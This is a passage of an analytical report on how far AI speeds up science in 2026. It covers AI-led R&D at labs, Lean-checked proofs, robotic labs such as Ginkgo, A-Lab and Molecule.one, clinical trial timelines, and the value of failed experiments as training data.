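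The agents have had a less obvious effect on the pace of progress. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's capabilities index since August 2025. Epoch AI's index for the whole field had risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, whereas METR found a near-doubling at Anthropic, though the OpenAI and Epoch AI indices use different tests. OpenAI's average also covers many months before its researchers used agents heavily. The agents' running time per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), so most of any speed-up may not show in the index yet.

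### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research in August, up from under 1% in February.

The rating uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find the problem itself, then develop, test and deploy a solution. Over 90% of Anthropic's research and development was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

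Anthropic's own models did the rating, using Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). The AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, for example, graded leniently. A consistently lenient rater would distort the level more than the trend. But the trend could also mislead, because if many tasks were just below AL4 in the spring, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all past that threshold at once.

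Some forecasters extrapolate Anthropic's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. But on this scale, AI could lead 100% of the work and still depend on people to choose what to work on by writing the high-level prompts.

### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

How much taste matters depends on the cost of being wrong. If each attempt costs *g* to produce and *c* to check, and succeeds with probability *p*, then on average

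cost of a success = (g + c) / p

Taste raises *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose an AI produces attempts for $10 each, and one in 10,000 succeeds. If checking is free, each success costs $100,000. If checking each attempt takes a $50,000 training run, each success costs about $500 million, and half the attempts would have to succeed to bring the cost back to $100,000.

Checking a mathematical proof takes almost no effort once someone has written it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. As with Claude's software proofs, people have to check only the statement being proved. A small program called the kernel checks the steps and accepts only what follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely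 to recur in another.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread along the number line. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that two organisations behind Lean and its main library certified it within a day.

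Alpöge steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. Claude then supplied key steps, including some that Alpöge couldn't yet explain. The collaboration took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alessandro Masullo, who released an incomplete draft of a different proof on the same day, had worked on his without AI for almost 12 years. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a *New York Times* article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

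There is some evidence that Alpöge's guidance mattered. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to try the hypothesis, and it failed, though it produced a new partial result. But Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, so a better model may explain as much of the later success as his guidance does. Claude also showed a little taste in the earlier attempt when it offered to write up the partial result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

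People contributed less to the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced on 6 November. The conjecture, from 2008, implies that quantum computers can't solve problems with exponentially fewer reads of their data than classical computers on most random inputs, which lack the hidden patterns quantum computers exploit. David Turturean built a research system around an unreleased Anthropic model, gave it the problem and checked the results. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that the AI had a complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice. The crucial step, a new inequality found by pairing binary inputs in a particular way, built on earlier work by human mathematicians. AI also wrote the first draft of the paper and the Lean version, according to Infobae's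 *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema cuántico* (2026).

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-unsolved mathematical problem by 2050. Even if Alpöge's guidance disqualifies the Riemann proof, the second result suggests that their date was more than 20 years too late. It also suggests that giving a single range for all of science is a mistake, since AI has reached the frontier of mathematics well before 2030.

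Both problems were famous, however, so people had already decided that they were worth solving. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is worth proving, so an AI that generated only true but pointless theorems would still pass every check.

### Compute, ideas or validation

AI research lies between mathematics and biology. Its experiments don't need test tubes, but the large ones use a lot of expensive computing power. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about what might hold back the automation of AI research.

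Sixteen of the researchers named possible constraints. Computing power came up in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with having them. Only two said the bottleneck would be validation, arguing that AI can easily produce lots of ideas but will struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. These counts cover only what people happened to mention, so someone who didn't bring up computing power may still think it matters.

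The two who named validation had a good point, because AI experiments give noisy results. Suppose 1% of an AI's ideas work, and a quick experiment passes 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Only about 14% of the ideas that pass will work. If the AI had better taste and 10% of its ideas worked, that share would rise to 64%. Mathematicians who use the proof checker Lean hardly face this problem, because it almost never passes a false proof.

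The researchers disagreed most about whether the path to automation was clear. Those at leading AI companies mostly thought incremental improvements would be enough, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. The student argued that most ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and models tend to learn what is typical. But a professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, much of which could become a huge search through design choices.

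Both sides had reasons to lean the way they did. Believers tend to join AI companies, which profit from bold promises, while academics who talk about runaway AI progress risk looking like cranks. One company researcher guessed that a 40-hour time horizon might be five doublings away and assumed four months for each, which pointed to spring or summer 2027. METR reported about 40 hours in November 2026, earlier than that estimate. This supports the optimists on AI's ability to carry out well-specified work, but it doesn't settle the argument about ideas.

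### Evidence on taste since the interviews

The most direct test of taste came in August 2026 and is described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. A Princeton-led team gave leading agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' results and rejected both.

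The reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents soon dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. They also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Their own automated reviews identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats to the paper.

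This fits the minority view from the interviews. The agents could produce promising ideas and see what was wrong with their papers, but they were bad at deciding which evidence should lead them to abandon a line of work. The study is small, though, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also predate GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

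OpenAI's November report, based on interviews with the people who built its latest models, gives a more mixed picture. According to Infobae, they credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, researchers in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea alone but said it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still attributed every idea to people.

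These are recollections from a few employees, and nobody has measured how much Codex's suggestions improved the model. But the recollections are evidence against the claim that language models can't contribute any ideas. METR's November tests of how well models design AI evaluations also suggest improvement. One of the OpenAI researchers still felt more capable than AI of judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

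Taste therefore still limits open-ended AI research at the end of 2026, but there is little reason to expect that to last many years. AI companies can run thousands of small experiments and train models to predict which ones will work. The main difficulty is that an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and a company can afford only a few tests at full scale.

### Sciences that depend on experiments

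OpenAI's 2028 goal concerns research on AI, so meeting it would help biology or chemistry mainly by producing better models. The mathematical results are more relevant to the theoretical parts of those sciences, where AI can derive consequences or find errors without experiments. But Matt Pines, chief executive of Physical Superintelligence, points out in UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* that even in physics, experiments must confirm what the calculations predict.

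If a project spends 10% of its time on thinking and 90% on experiments, an AI that made the thinking instantaneous would speed it up by only 11%. If the AI also chose experiments well enough to halve the number needed, the project would go 2.2 times as fast. Choosing experiments well helps more than fast reasoning here, but it is also harder to learn. A model that designs training experiments can get the result of a small one within hours, while Field and colleagues' doctoral student noted that showing a new drug to be effective can take months or years.

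## AI-run laboratories and the time experiments take

In most experimental research, a researcher chooses something to test, plans the test, carries it out and uses the result to plan the next one. In a wet lab, several of these steps depend on physical processes that better thinking can't speed up.

| Step | What happens | What sets its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Decide what to test | Reading and thinking, which AI shortens |
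| Protocol | Fix the amounts, times and controls | Planning, which AI shortens |
| Materials | Buy or make chemicals, DNA and cells | Deliveries and the growth of cells |
| Run | Mix, heat or incubate the samples | Chemistry and biology (robots save only handling time) |
| Measurement | Read the outcome | Instruments, or how fast a patient's disease changes |
| Analysis | Work out what the outcome means | Calculation and judgment, which AI shortens |
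| Next round | Choose a new test | The choice is quick with AI, but the waiting starts again |

Analysis is already much quicker than it was. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), biologists working on immune cells describe giving GPT-5 Pro their laboratory data. Within minutes it offered insights they had missed despite knowing the field well. It also proposed follow-up experiments that held up in the lab, though someone still had to carry them out.

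### What faster thinking saves

The formula for a programmer's speed-up with AI is a form of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. For a research project it becomes:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that work gets. Suppose a project takes 12 months, of which 8 are laboratory time and 4 are reading, planning and analysis. If AI makes the reading, planning and analysis a hundred times faster, f is a third, s is 100 and the overall speed-up is 1.49, so the project takes 8.04 months.

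An infinitely fast AI would save only about one more day. An AI four times as fast as the researchers would cut the project to 9 months, so most of the possible gain comes from the first fourfold increase in speed.

Amdahl's law treats the 8 laboratory months as fixed, but AI and robots can reduce them by changing the number of rounds:

project time = rounds × (desk time per round + laboratory time per round)

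Say the project has eight rounds, each with half a month at the desk and a month in the laboratory. If the researchers can learn as much in three rounds, and AI does the desk work, the project takes about three months instead of twelve. Laboratory time falls by five months and desk time by about four.

One way to reduce the number of rounds is to run many experiments at once. This works well when there are few enough possibilities to test, but often there are too many. A mixture of 20 ingredients, each at one of five concentrations, has about 95 trillion versions, so even a robot that tests tens of thousands covers only a tiny fraction. The other way is to choose experiments whose results rule out more possibilities.

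Whether to run experiments one after another or side by side depends partly on how long each one takes. PoLARIS, a robotic laboratory built by researchers at North Carolina State and Brown universities, makes light-emitting nanomaterials in small droplets. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, using each result to adjust the next recipe. If each experiment had taken 20 hours, running 120 in a row would have taken 100 days, and the researchers would have had to run many side by side instead.

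### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published a much larger test of this loop. GPT-5 directed Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston to search for a cheaper way to make proteins by cell-free protein synthesis. Biologists usually make a protein by putting DNA into living cells. The cell-free method instead adds the DNA to lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, along with salts, sugars and other ingredients. The method is useful for testing new proteins, but it is expensive, and the ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict.

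GPT-5 designed plates with 384 wells, and each plate tested 78 mixtures four times. Robots filled the wells, kept the plates warm for about 20 hours and measured how brightly the fluorescent test protein glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the data, wrote notes on unexpected results and designed more plates.

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report six rounds of experiments in six months, which tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. The whole project used more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures. The cheapest mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the published record of $698. The best yields were 27% higher than the record mixture's.

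| Round | Plates | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 had no example mixtures or earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | It had the first round's data |
| 3 | 64 | It could use extra ingredients, many of which it had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | It got a computer, web access, fuller data and the paper describing the record; people had improved the DNA and the lysate |
| 5 | 62 | Much the same as round 4 |
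| 6 | 128 | The team chose designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning against experts' criteria |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) stresses that GPT-5 set the new record within three rounds and two months of getting the computer and the papers. But better DNA and lysate arrived in the same round that results jumped, so nobody can tell how much of the jump came from the computer and the papers.

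The protocol, written by Ginkgo's staff, also contributed to the saving. Lysate and DNA made up over 90% of the record mixture's cost, and the protocol gave every reaction the same, smaller amounts of both (25% lysate instead of 30%, and about 40% less DNA). If the yield had risen but the mixture's cost per litre had stayed the same, the cost per gram would have fallen by 21%, to about $549. The rest of the saving came from a cheaper mixture, mostly because it used less lysate and DNA. GPT-5 still had to find a combination of other ingredients that would produce more protein with these smaller amounts.

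There is good evidence that GPT-5 understood the problem. Before it saw the record paper, it had suggested several of the ingredients crucial to that record. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design errors, although software had first rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out. Smith and colleagues compared GPT-5's mixtures with the published record, not with those of an ordinary optimisation program using the same robots, so it's unclear how much a language model added. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory had set the record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

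People prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines. In response to criticism in GPT-5's notes of how much identical wells differed in the first round, staff tested the liquids by hand and changed several stock solutions, which reduced the typical variation from over 40% in some early plates to 17%. They also bought the ingredients GPT-5 requested and remade the final mixtures in larger tubes.

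### Where the six months went

The proteins formed during six 20-hour incubations, which add up to five days, or about 3% of the six-month project. The plates in a round didn't all run together, and some waited up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. But much of the remaining time probably went on preparing materials, obtaining new ingredients and fixing the process.

The last three rounds took about 20 days each. If better organisation cut a round to three days, six rounds would fit into less than three weeks without any change in the biology. For experiments like these, the slowness of the wet lab in Wesney's table is therefore mostly a logistics problem, which more equipment and money can reduce. Smith and colleagues note that materials, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in such a laboratory, so companies would also have to pay for the extra rounds.

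Faster experiments may still produce results that don't apply more widely. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, they could detect nine, but only six reached levels high enough to see with a standard laboratory method. OpenAI says nobody has yet shown that the savings extend to other proteins or other cell-free systems.

### The dispute over A-Lab's materials

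An earlier robotic laboratory, A-Lab, shows that errors in measurement and analysis can undo the gain in speed. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley used it to make inorganic powders that calculations had predicted to be stable. Its software chose recipes by analogy with published ones, and robots mixed and heated the ingredients. The software then used X-ray patterns to judge whether the result was the intended material, and tried another recipe if it wasn't.

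*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that A-Lab made 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days. The corrected paper reports 36 successes from 57 targets. A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30% produced their target. Recipes based on published work accounted for 30 of the 36 successes, so learning from failed attempts added only six.

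Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of A-Lab's materials was new. The predicted crystals had separate positions for each element, but in real crystals different elements often share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in some mixed salts. Leeman and colleagues concluded that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder. The X-ray patterns of ordered and disordered versions can be almost identical, and A-Lab's software did not reliably distinguish them.

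Szymanski and colleagues replied in their *Author Correction* that "new" meant new to A-Lab's software, not necessarily to science. They re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. They also removed one material that had been in the training data by mistake. They counted partly disordered versions of a target as successes, which is why they report 36 successes while Leeman and colleagues find no discoveries. A-Lab remains good evidence that robots can make a requested powder without supervision, but weak evidence that they can discover materials.

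A-Lab heated its samples for only four hours, and some reactions needed longer. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets it failed to make. When the researchers reground some of the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more of the materials.

### A new reaction in 31 days

A-Lab and GPT-5 worked towards goals that people had set. In October 2026 Google and the chemistry start-up Molecule.one tested whether AI could also choose what to look for. They combined the model Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, Molecule.one's system for planning experiments and running its robotic laboratory. They asked the AI to find a valuable new reaction that would work in a single container, and gave it a few hints about where to look.

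IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, which retells a TechCrunch report, describes a project that began on 2 October. Within three days the AI had an idea and a detailed plan for joining two common building blocks of drugs by removing a nitrogen atom. On 12 October Maria spent 30 minutes planning 384 experiments, which chemists then adjusted. The robots started two days later, and Maria finished analysing the results six days after that.

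The first round almost completely failed. Chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients, present in nearly all 384 experiments, reacted badly with each other, which neither they nor the AI had predicted. One experiment without that pair had worked, so they and the AI replaced one of the two ingredients. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that the next round succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts and the last in six of seven. By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction worked with a broad range of starting chemicals.

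The failed round shows a weakness of running experiments in parallel. A mistake shared by all of them can ruin the whole batch, and the team learns little more from making it 384 times than from making it a few times. A small trial run could have caught the problem earlier, but it would have added a round. Varying the ingredients more within the first batch might have taken less time, since the one design that left out the bad pair showed the team how to proceed.

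Molecule.one had run a larger project with OpenAI earlier in the year, using GPT-5.4 and Maria to improve a reaction that medicinal chemists often use. According to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, the system ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. When chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand at a larger scale, 11 gave higher yields than before.

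OpenAI says people chose which of GPT-5.4's proposals to test and corrected some of the experimental plans. Molecule.one's Jastrzębski writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the work took three months from the first idea to a finished paper. The October project took one month but ran far fewer reactions, so comparing them can't show how fast such laboratories are improving.

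These laboratories are also unusual. Molecule.one designed its equipment for AI from the start. Its chief executive, Piotr Byrski, says that automating one part of an ordinary laboratory mostly creates new bottlenecks in the steps around it, because the workflow relies on people to notice and fix small problems. Amdahl's law therefore applies within the laboratory too. The steps that aren't automated limit how much time is saved, so a university department that buys one robot is unlikely to get results in 31 days.

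### Epoch AI's forecast for biology

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolates test results to estimate what AI will do in several sciences by 2030. In molecular biology, it forecasts that AI will be able to answer open-ended questions about laboratory protocols by then, though this forecast is highly uncertain. It also forecasts that within a few years AI will solve a leading test of how small molecules attach to proteins. Predicting whether any two proteins will interact should take longer, especially for proteins unlike those in the training data.

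Epoch AI thinks biologists will need fewer laboratory hours to investigate each possible drug target, partly because AI can sometimes replace an experiment. For example, a team studying malaria had struggled for years to work out the details of one protein's structure. The details became clear when they combined their own model with a structure predicted by AlphaFold, a DeepMind program.

The report's more modest general estimate is that AI assistants are likely to make researchers at least 10–20% more productive at work outside the laboratory. In the 12-month project, a 20% gain on the desk work would save only about three weeks.

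This estimate is a minimum, and some of the report's expectations for desk research have already proved cautious. Epoch AI was unsure when AI would prove substantial mathematical results by itself but thought it plausible before 2030, and AI did so in 2026. Biologists could likewise get very capable AI assistants well before 2030. Epoch AI's expectation that physical research will advance less than digital research is safer, because it depends on how long experiments take, not on what AI will be able to do.

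### Clinical trials

Tests on patients are the slowest experiments. Epoch AI reports that a new drug typically takes eight years to get through trials and approval. At that pace, a drug that AI designed today would reach the market around the end of 2034, even if it entered trials immediately. Most of the drugs that regulators approve in 2030 are already in trials.

Forecasts for "scientific discovery" depend heavily on what counts as a discovery. The early part of Wesney's 2030–2038 range looks late for some areas of chemistry if a new reaction or a promising molecule is enough. But if the discovery has to be a medicine shown to work, AI could be better than any biologist in 2028 and still not have discovered an approved drug until the mid-2030s.

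The LEAP experts gave "rapid" progress by 2030 an average probability of 23%. That looks too high for the same reason, because in that scenario AI develops cancer cures by itself. A cure approved at the end of 2030 would normally have entered trials around the end of 2022. The estimate makes more sense if trials become much shorter, or if the experts would count a cure before regulators approve it.

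AI could save more time before clinical trials start than during them. One study that Epoch AI cites found a median of 28 years between the start of research on a new kind of drug target and the first trials. If AI cut those 28 years to two and the trials still took eight, the total would fall from 36 years to 10. This is only a rough guide to the possible savings, because the figures come from different studies and scientists don't work continuously on one target for 28 years.

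AI could also make trials more productive without making them shorter. About half of the drugs that enter each of the three phases fail, so about one in eight gets through all three. If better predictions raised the success rate to 70% per phase, about one in three would get through. Companies would get 2.7 times as many drugs from the same number of candidates, although each would still take eight years.

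Larger trials can save some time when researchers are waiting for a certain number of events. If they need to see 300 strokes and 2% of patients have one each year, a trial with 5,000 patients would take about three years and one with 15,000 about one year. But recruiting three times as many people is expensive, and a side effect that appears only after five years of treatment would still take at least five years to detect.

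Another option is to use a surrogate measure, which changes sooner than the outcome patients care about. A cancer trial can measure whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long people live. But a better result on the surrogate doesn't always mean a better outcome. The protein experiments had a harmless version of this problem, because they used small plates as a stand-in for larger tubes. Of the six best mixtures Smith and colleagues list, the one that was cheapest in tubes made the least protein in the plates.

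Simulation would be faster still, but AI simulations aren't close to replacing clinical trials. AI's predictions of whether a drug will work or be toxic are, according to Epoch AI, better than chance within narrow areas that experts have set up, which makes them useful for deciding what to test. Before regulators could accept a simulation in place of a trial, someone would have to compare its predictions with the results of many real trials, which would take years to collect.

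Regulators could save time sooner by approving a method once instead of approving every product made with it. Manufacturers can already update mRNA vaccines each year without repeating the whole approval process, and Epoch AI suggests that AI might help create other treatments that can be updated this way. The first product would still need full trials, but later versions could reach patients much faster.

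## Failed experiments as missing training data

Most experiments fail, and scientists seldom publish the failures. Alexander Norquist, a chemist at Haverford College, told the college that a paper on five compounds describes five reactions, though finding the compounds might have taken a hundred. AI models trained on papers therefore learn mostly from successes. Wesney counts the missing failures as a constraint on AI in science, separate from slow wet labs.

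### How publishing distorts the success rate

Suppose chemists try 1,000 reactions and 100 of them work. They publish 90 of the successes and only 10 of the 900 failures. The success rate in the published results is 90%, when the true rate is 10%.

The missing failures are fairly easy to correct for if chemists leave them out at random. Chemists publish 90% of successes and 1.1% of failures, so the odds of success in the literature are 81 times too high, and dividing a model's predicted odds by 81 corrects them. A reaction the model rates at 99% really has a 55% chance of working, and one it rates at 50% has a chance of about 1%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the reactions, so the model could still pick the best candidates from a list without it.

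In practice nobody knows the right number to divide by, and chemists don't choose at random which failures to leave out. Ten failures are also too few to learn from. If 300 of the 900 failed because the mixture was too acidic, a model trained on only ten failures can hardly discover the pattern. *Enhancing chemical synthesis* cites a warning that models trained only on successes may propose unrealistic ways to make a molecule.

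Strieth-Kalthoff, Sandfort and colleagues, in *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity*, measured how an excess of successes in the training data affects predictions of yield, the share of the possible product that a reaction actually gives. According to the summary in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a position paper by Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), the correlation between predicted and real yields fell from 0.78 to 0.49 when the excess matched that in the literature, and the effect was worse for smaller datasets.

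Even if chemists published every failure, the literature would still be skewed, because they keep choosing the same reagents. In one type of reaction, almost 45,000 of 75,600 published examples used the same reagent. Copying that imbalance into the training data raised the prediction error by about 30%.

### Ten years of notebooks at Haverford

The best-known attempt to use unpublished failures came from Norquist's laboratory. Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues described it in *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (*Nature*, 2016). The laboratory had spent a decade trying to grow crystals of vanadium selenites, which contain vanadium, selenium, oxygen and an organic component. The team had to transcribe the failed attempts from unpublished notes, according to *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (Physics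 Today, 2016).

The resulting database held nearly 4,000 reactions, with almost 300 properties for each. The team used it to train a support vector machine, a program that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples, in this case successful and failed reactions.

The model and the chemists then each recommended conditions for new combinations of ingredients, and the team tested them. Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* reports that crystals formed in 89% of the model's cases and 78% of the chemists', so the model failed half as often. According to ChemistryViews, the model did equally well with organic ingredients unlike the familiar ones. This suggests that it wasn't just copying the conditions of the most similar known reaction.

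The chemists also turned the model's predictions into a decision tree, a kind of flowchart, and drew three new hypotheses from it about when crystals form. One was that sodium matters more when the charge within the organic ingredient barely shifts in an electric field.

The study is good evidence that a model trained on records of failures can beat experienced chemists at a narrow task. It is unclear how much the failures contributed, because the reported comparison was with people, not with a model trained on fewer failures.

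### How much failures add to a model

Some later studies have tried to isolate the effect of failures. In a 2019 project described in *Survey on Recent Progress of AI for Chemistry* (2025), researchers used a robot to recreate failed attempts at making a metal-organic framework, a porous crystal built from metal atoms and organic links. After adding these failures to their data, they found the best conditions anyone had reported for making it.

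Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, measured the gain. They started with a language model trained on US patents to predict the products of reactions. They then trained it further on one family of reactions, in which a failure meant a wrong product, such as a molecule with a bromine atom in the wrong place. Ordinary fine-tuning used only the successes. To include the failures, they used reinforcement learning, which rewarded predictions that a second model classed as likely successes.

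| Successes | Failures | Training method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | None | Fine-tuning | 54.9% |
| 22 | 748 | Reinforcement learning | 58.6% |
| 220 | None | Fine-tuning | 68.5% |
| 220 | 748 | Reinforcement learning | 63.2% |

Adding failures helped when the training set had few successes, but with ten times as many successes, the model did better without the failures. Adding 198 successes raised accuracy by 13.6 percentage points, while adding 748 failures to the small set raised it by 3.6, so each success improved accuracy about 14 times as much as each failure, on average. If missing failures were the main thing holding such models back, adding them should have helped more.

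However, the test favoured successes because it scored the model only on reactions that work, giving no credit for predicting that a reaction will fail. The two training methods also differ in more than their data, and a better method might make better use of the failures. On real laboratory screening data, Toniato and colleagues found small gains both when successes were scarce (from 61.0% to 64.4%) and when they were plentiful (from 87.7% to 89.1%).

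These results are compatible with the large effect on yield predictions. A model mostly needs examples of working reactions to predict what a working reaction makes, but it also needs examples of failed reactions to predict whether a reaction will work at all.

### Invented failures and real ones

Data on real failures is scarce, so researchers often generate artificial examples. *Computational framework for multistep metabolic pathway design* (2026) applied known reaction rules to 18,058 compounds and produced more than 113 million reactions that supposedly don't occur in nature. The researchers removed any known to occur, but they couldn't remove real reactions that nobody has recorded.

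Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FREA*, checked how reliable such labels are. Two chemists judged 751 reactions without knowing where each came from. A reaction counted as feasible if the listed ingredients could give the product under some reasonable conditions. Of 289 artificial reactions, most of which should have been impossible, the chemists judged 33 feasible.

Real failures were even less reliable examples of impossible reactions. Of 93 reactions that had yielded nothing in the laboratory, the chemists thought 79 could work under other conditions. That count rests on judgment rather than experiments, and whoever first ran the reactions presumably expected them to work too. But a model clearly learns very little from a record marked only "failed", and may be misled by it. A useful record also includes the temperature, solvent and other conditions.

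Yu and colleagues also tested whether artificial failures improve a model that screens reactions. They measured how often the model ranked a feasible reaction above an infeasible one, where guessing would score 50%. Training with artificial failures raised the average across four sources of reactions from 72.8% to 75.2%. The score did not improve on proposals from the AI models that plan how to make molecules (78.9% before, 77.0% after), which are the proposals a screening model would have to check in practice.

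The artificial failures came from five methods. After the extra training, the model was much better at spotting failures from two of the methods and worse at spotting failures from the other three. It may have learned patterns specific to certain methods more than it learned chemistry.

General-purpose AI models too often judge that a reaction will work, as one would expect if they had learned mostly from successful reactions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each rejected only about half of the infeasible proposals from planning models, and only 4 of the 14 zero-yield reactions that the chemists considered infeasible. Even so, with feasible and infeasible reactions weighted equally, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average accuracy of all the systems, including models built for chemistry. Its score was only 68%, so greater general ability has made up for at most some of the missing data.

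### Laboratories that keep their failures

Periodic Labs, a start-up that launched in 2025 after raising $300 million, has made failed experiments part of its business plan. Co-founder Liam Fedus, who had helped create ChatGPT, said at the launch that the company's automated laboratories would generate "valuable negative results which are seldom published", according to Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'*.

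In an interview described in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), Fedus said that a useful record has to include the hypothesis, the method and the result. The company first had its scientists wear cameras, which they disliked, and then switched to voice notes and uploaded notebook pages. The laboratory soon produced more data than its staff could interpret.

Periodic Labs released its first model, Periodic Neon, in September 2026. Neon interprets X-ray patterns like those in the dispute over A-Lab, and its training included data from the company's own laboratory. The company claims Neon beats GPT-6 Astra, but it designed the test itself. Reading these patterns more accurately would prevent some mistakes, but it isn't evidence that training on records of failures makes a model better at choosing experiments.

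Other laboratories also produce failed experiments as a by-product. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that Radical AI, a rival in New York, can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day. At that rate, it would take about five months to match the number of reactions Haverford's chemists accumulated in ten years. Outsiders may never see the failures, because data that "exists nowhere else", as Periodic Labs describes its own, is worth more to a company that keeps it private.

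Public collections have grown more slowly. Haverford put its database online and invited other chemists to add their failures. The Open Reaction Database, a shared collection of structured records, is another source, but *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) notes that such open datasets are still smaller than industry's private archives. Chemistry World's *Yield-predicting AI needs chemists to stop ignoring failed experiments* reports that Strieth-Kalthoff has asked chemists to publish their worst results along with their best. Chemists have little reason to write up a reaction that didn't work, and the necessary change in culture is likely to take a long time, according to *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence*.

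Bisht and colleagues want journals to accept negative results and funders to require records of failed experiments. They also propose a public register in which AI systems would have to enter each hypothesis before testing it. The systems could do this automatically, and the register would accumulate failures over time. The register would work only if companies agreed to reveal what they were testing.

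### What chemists remember

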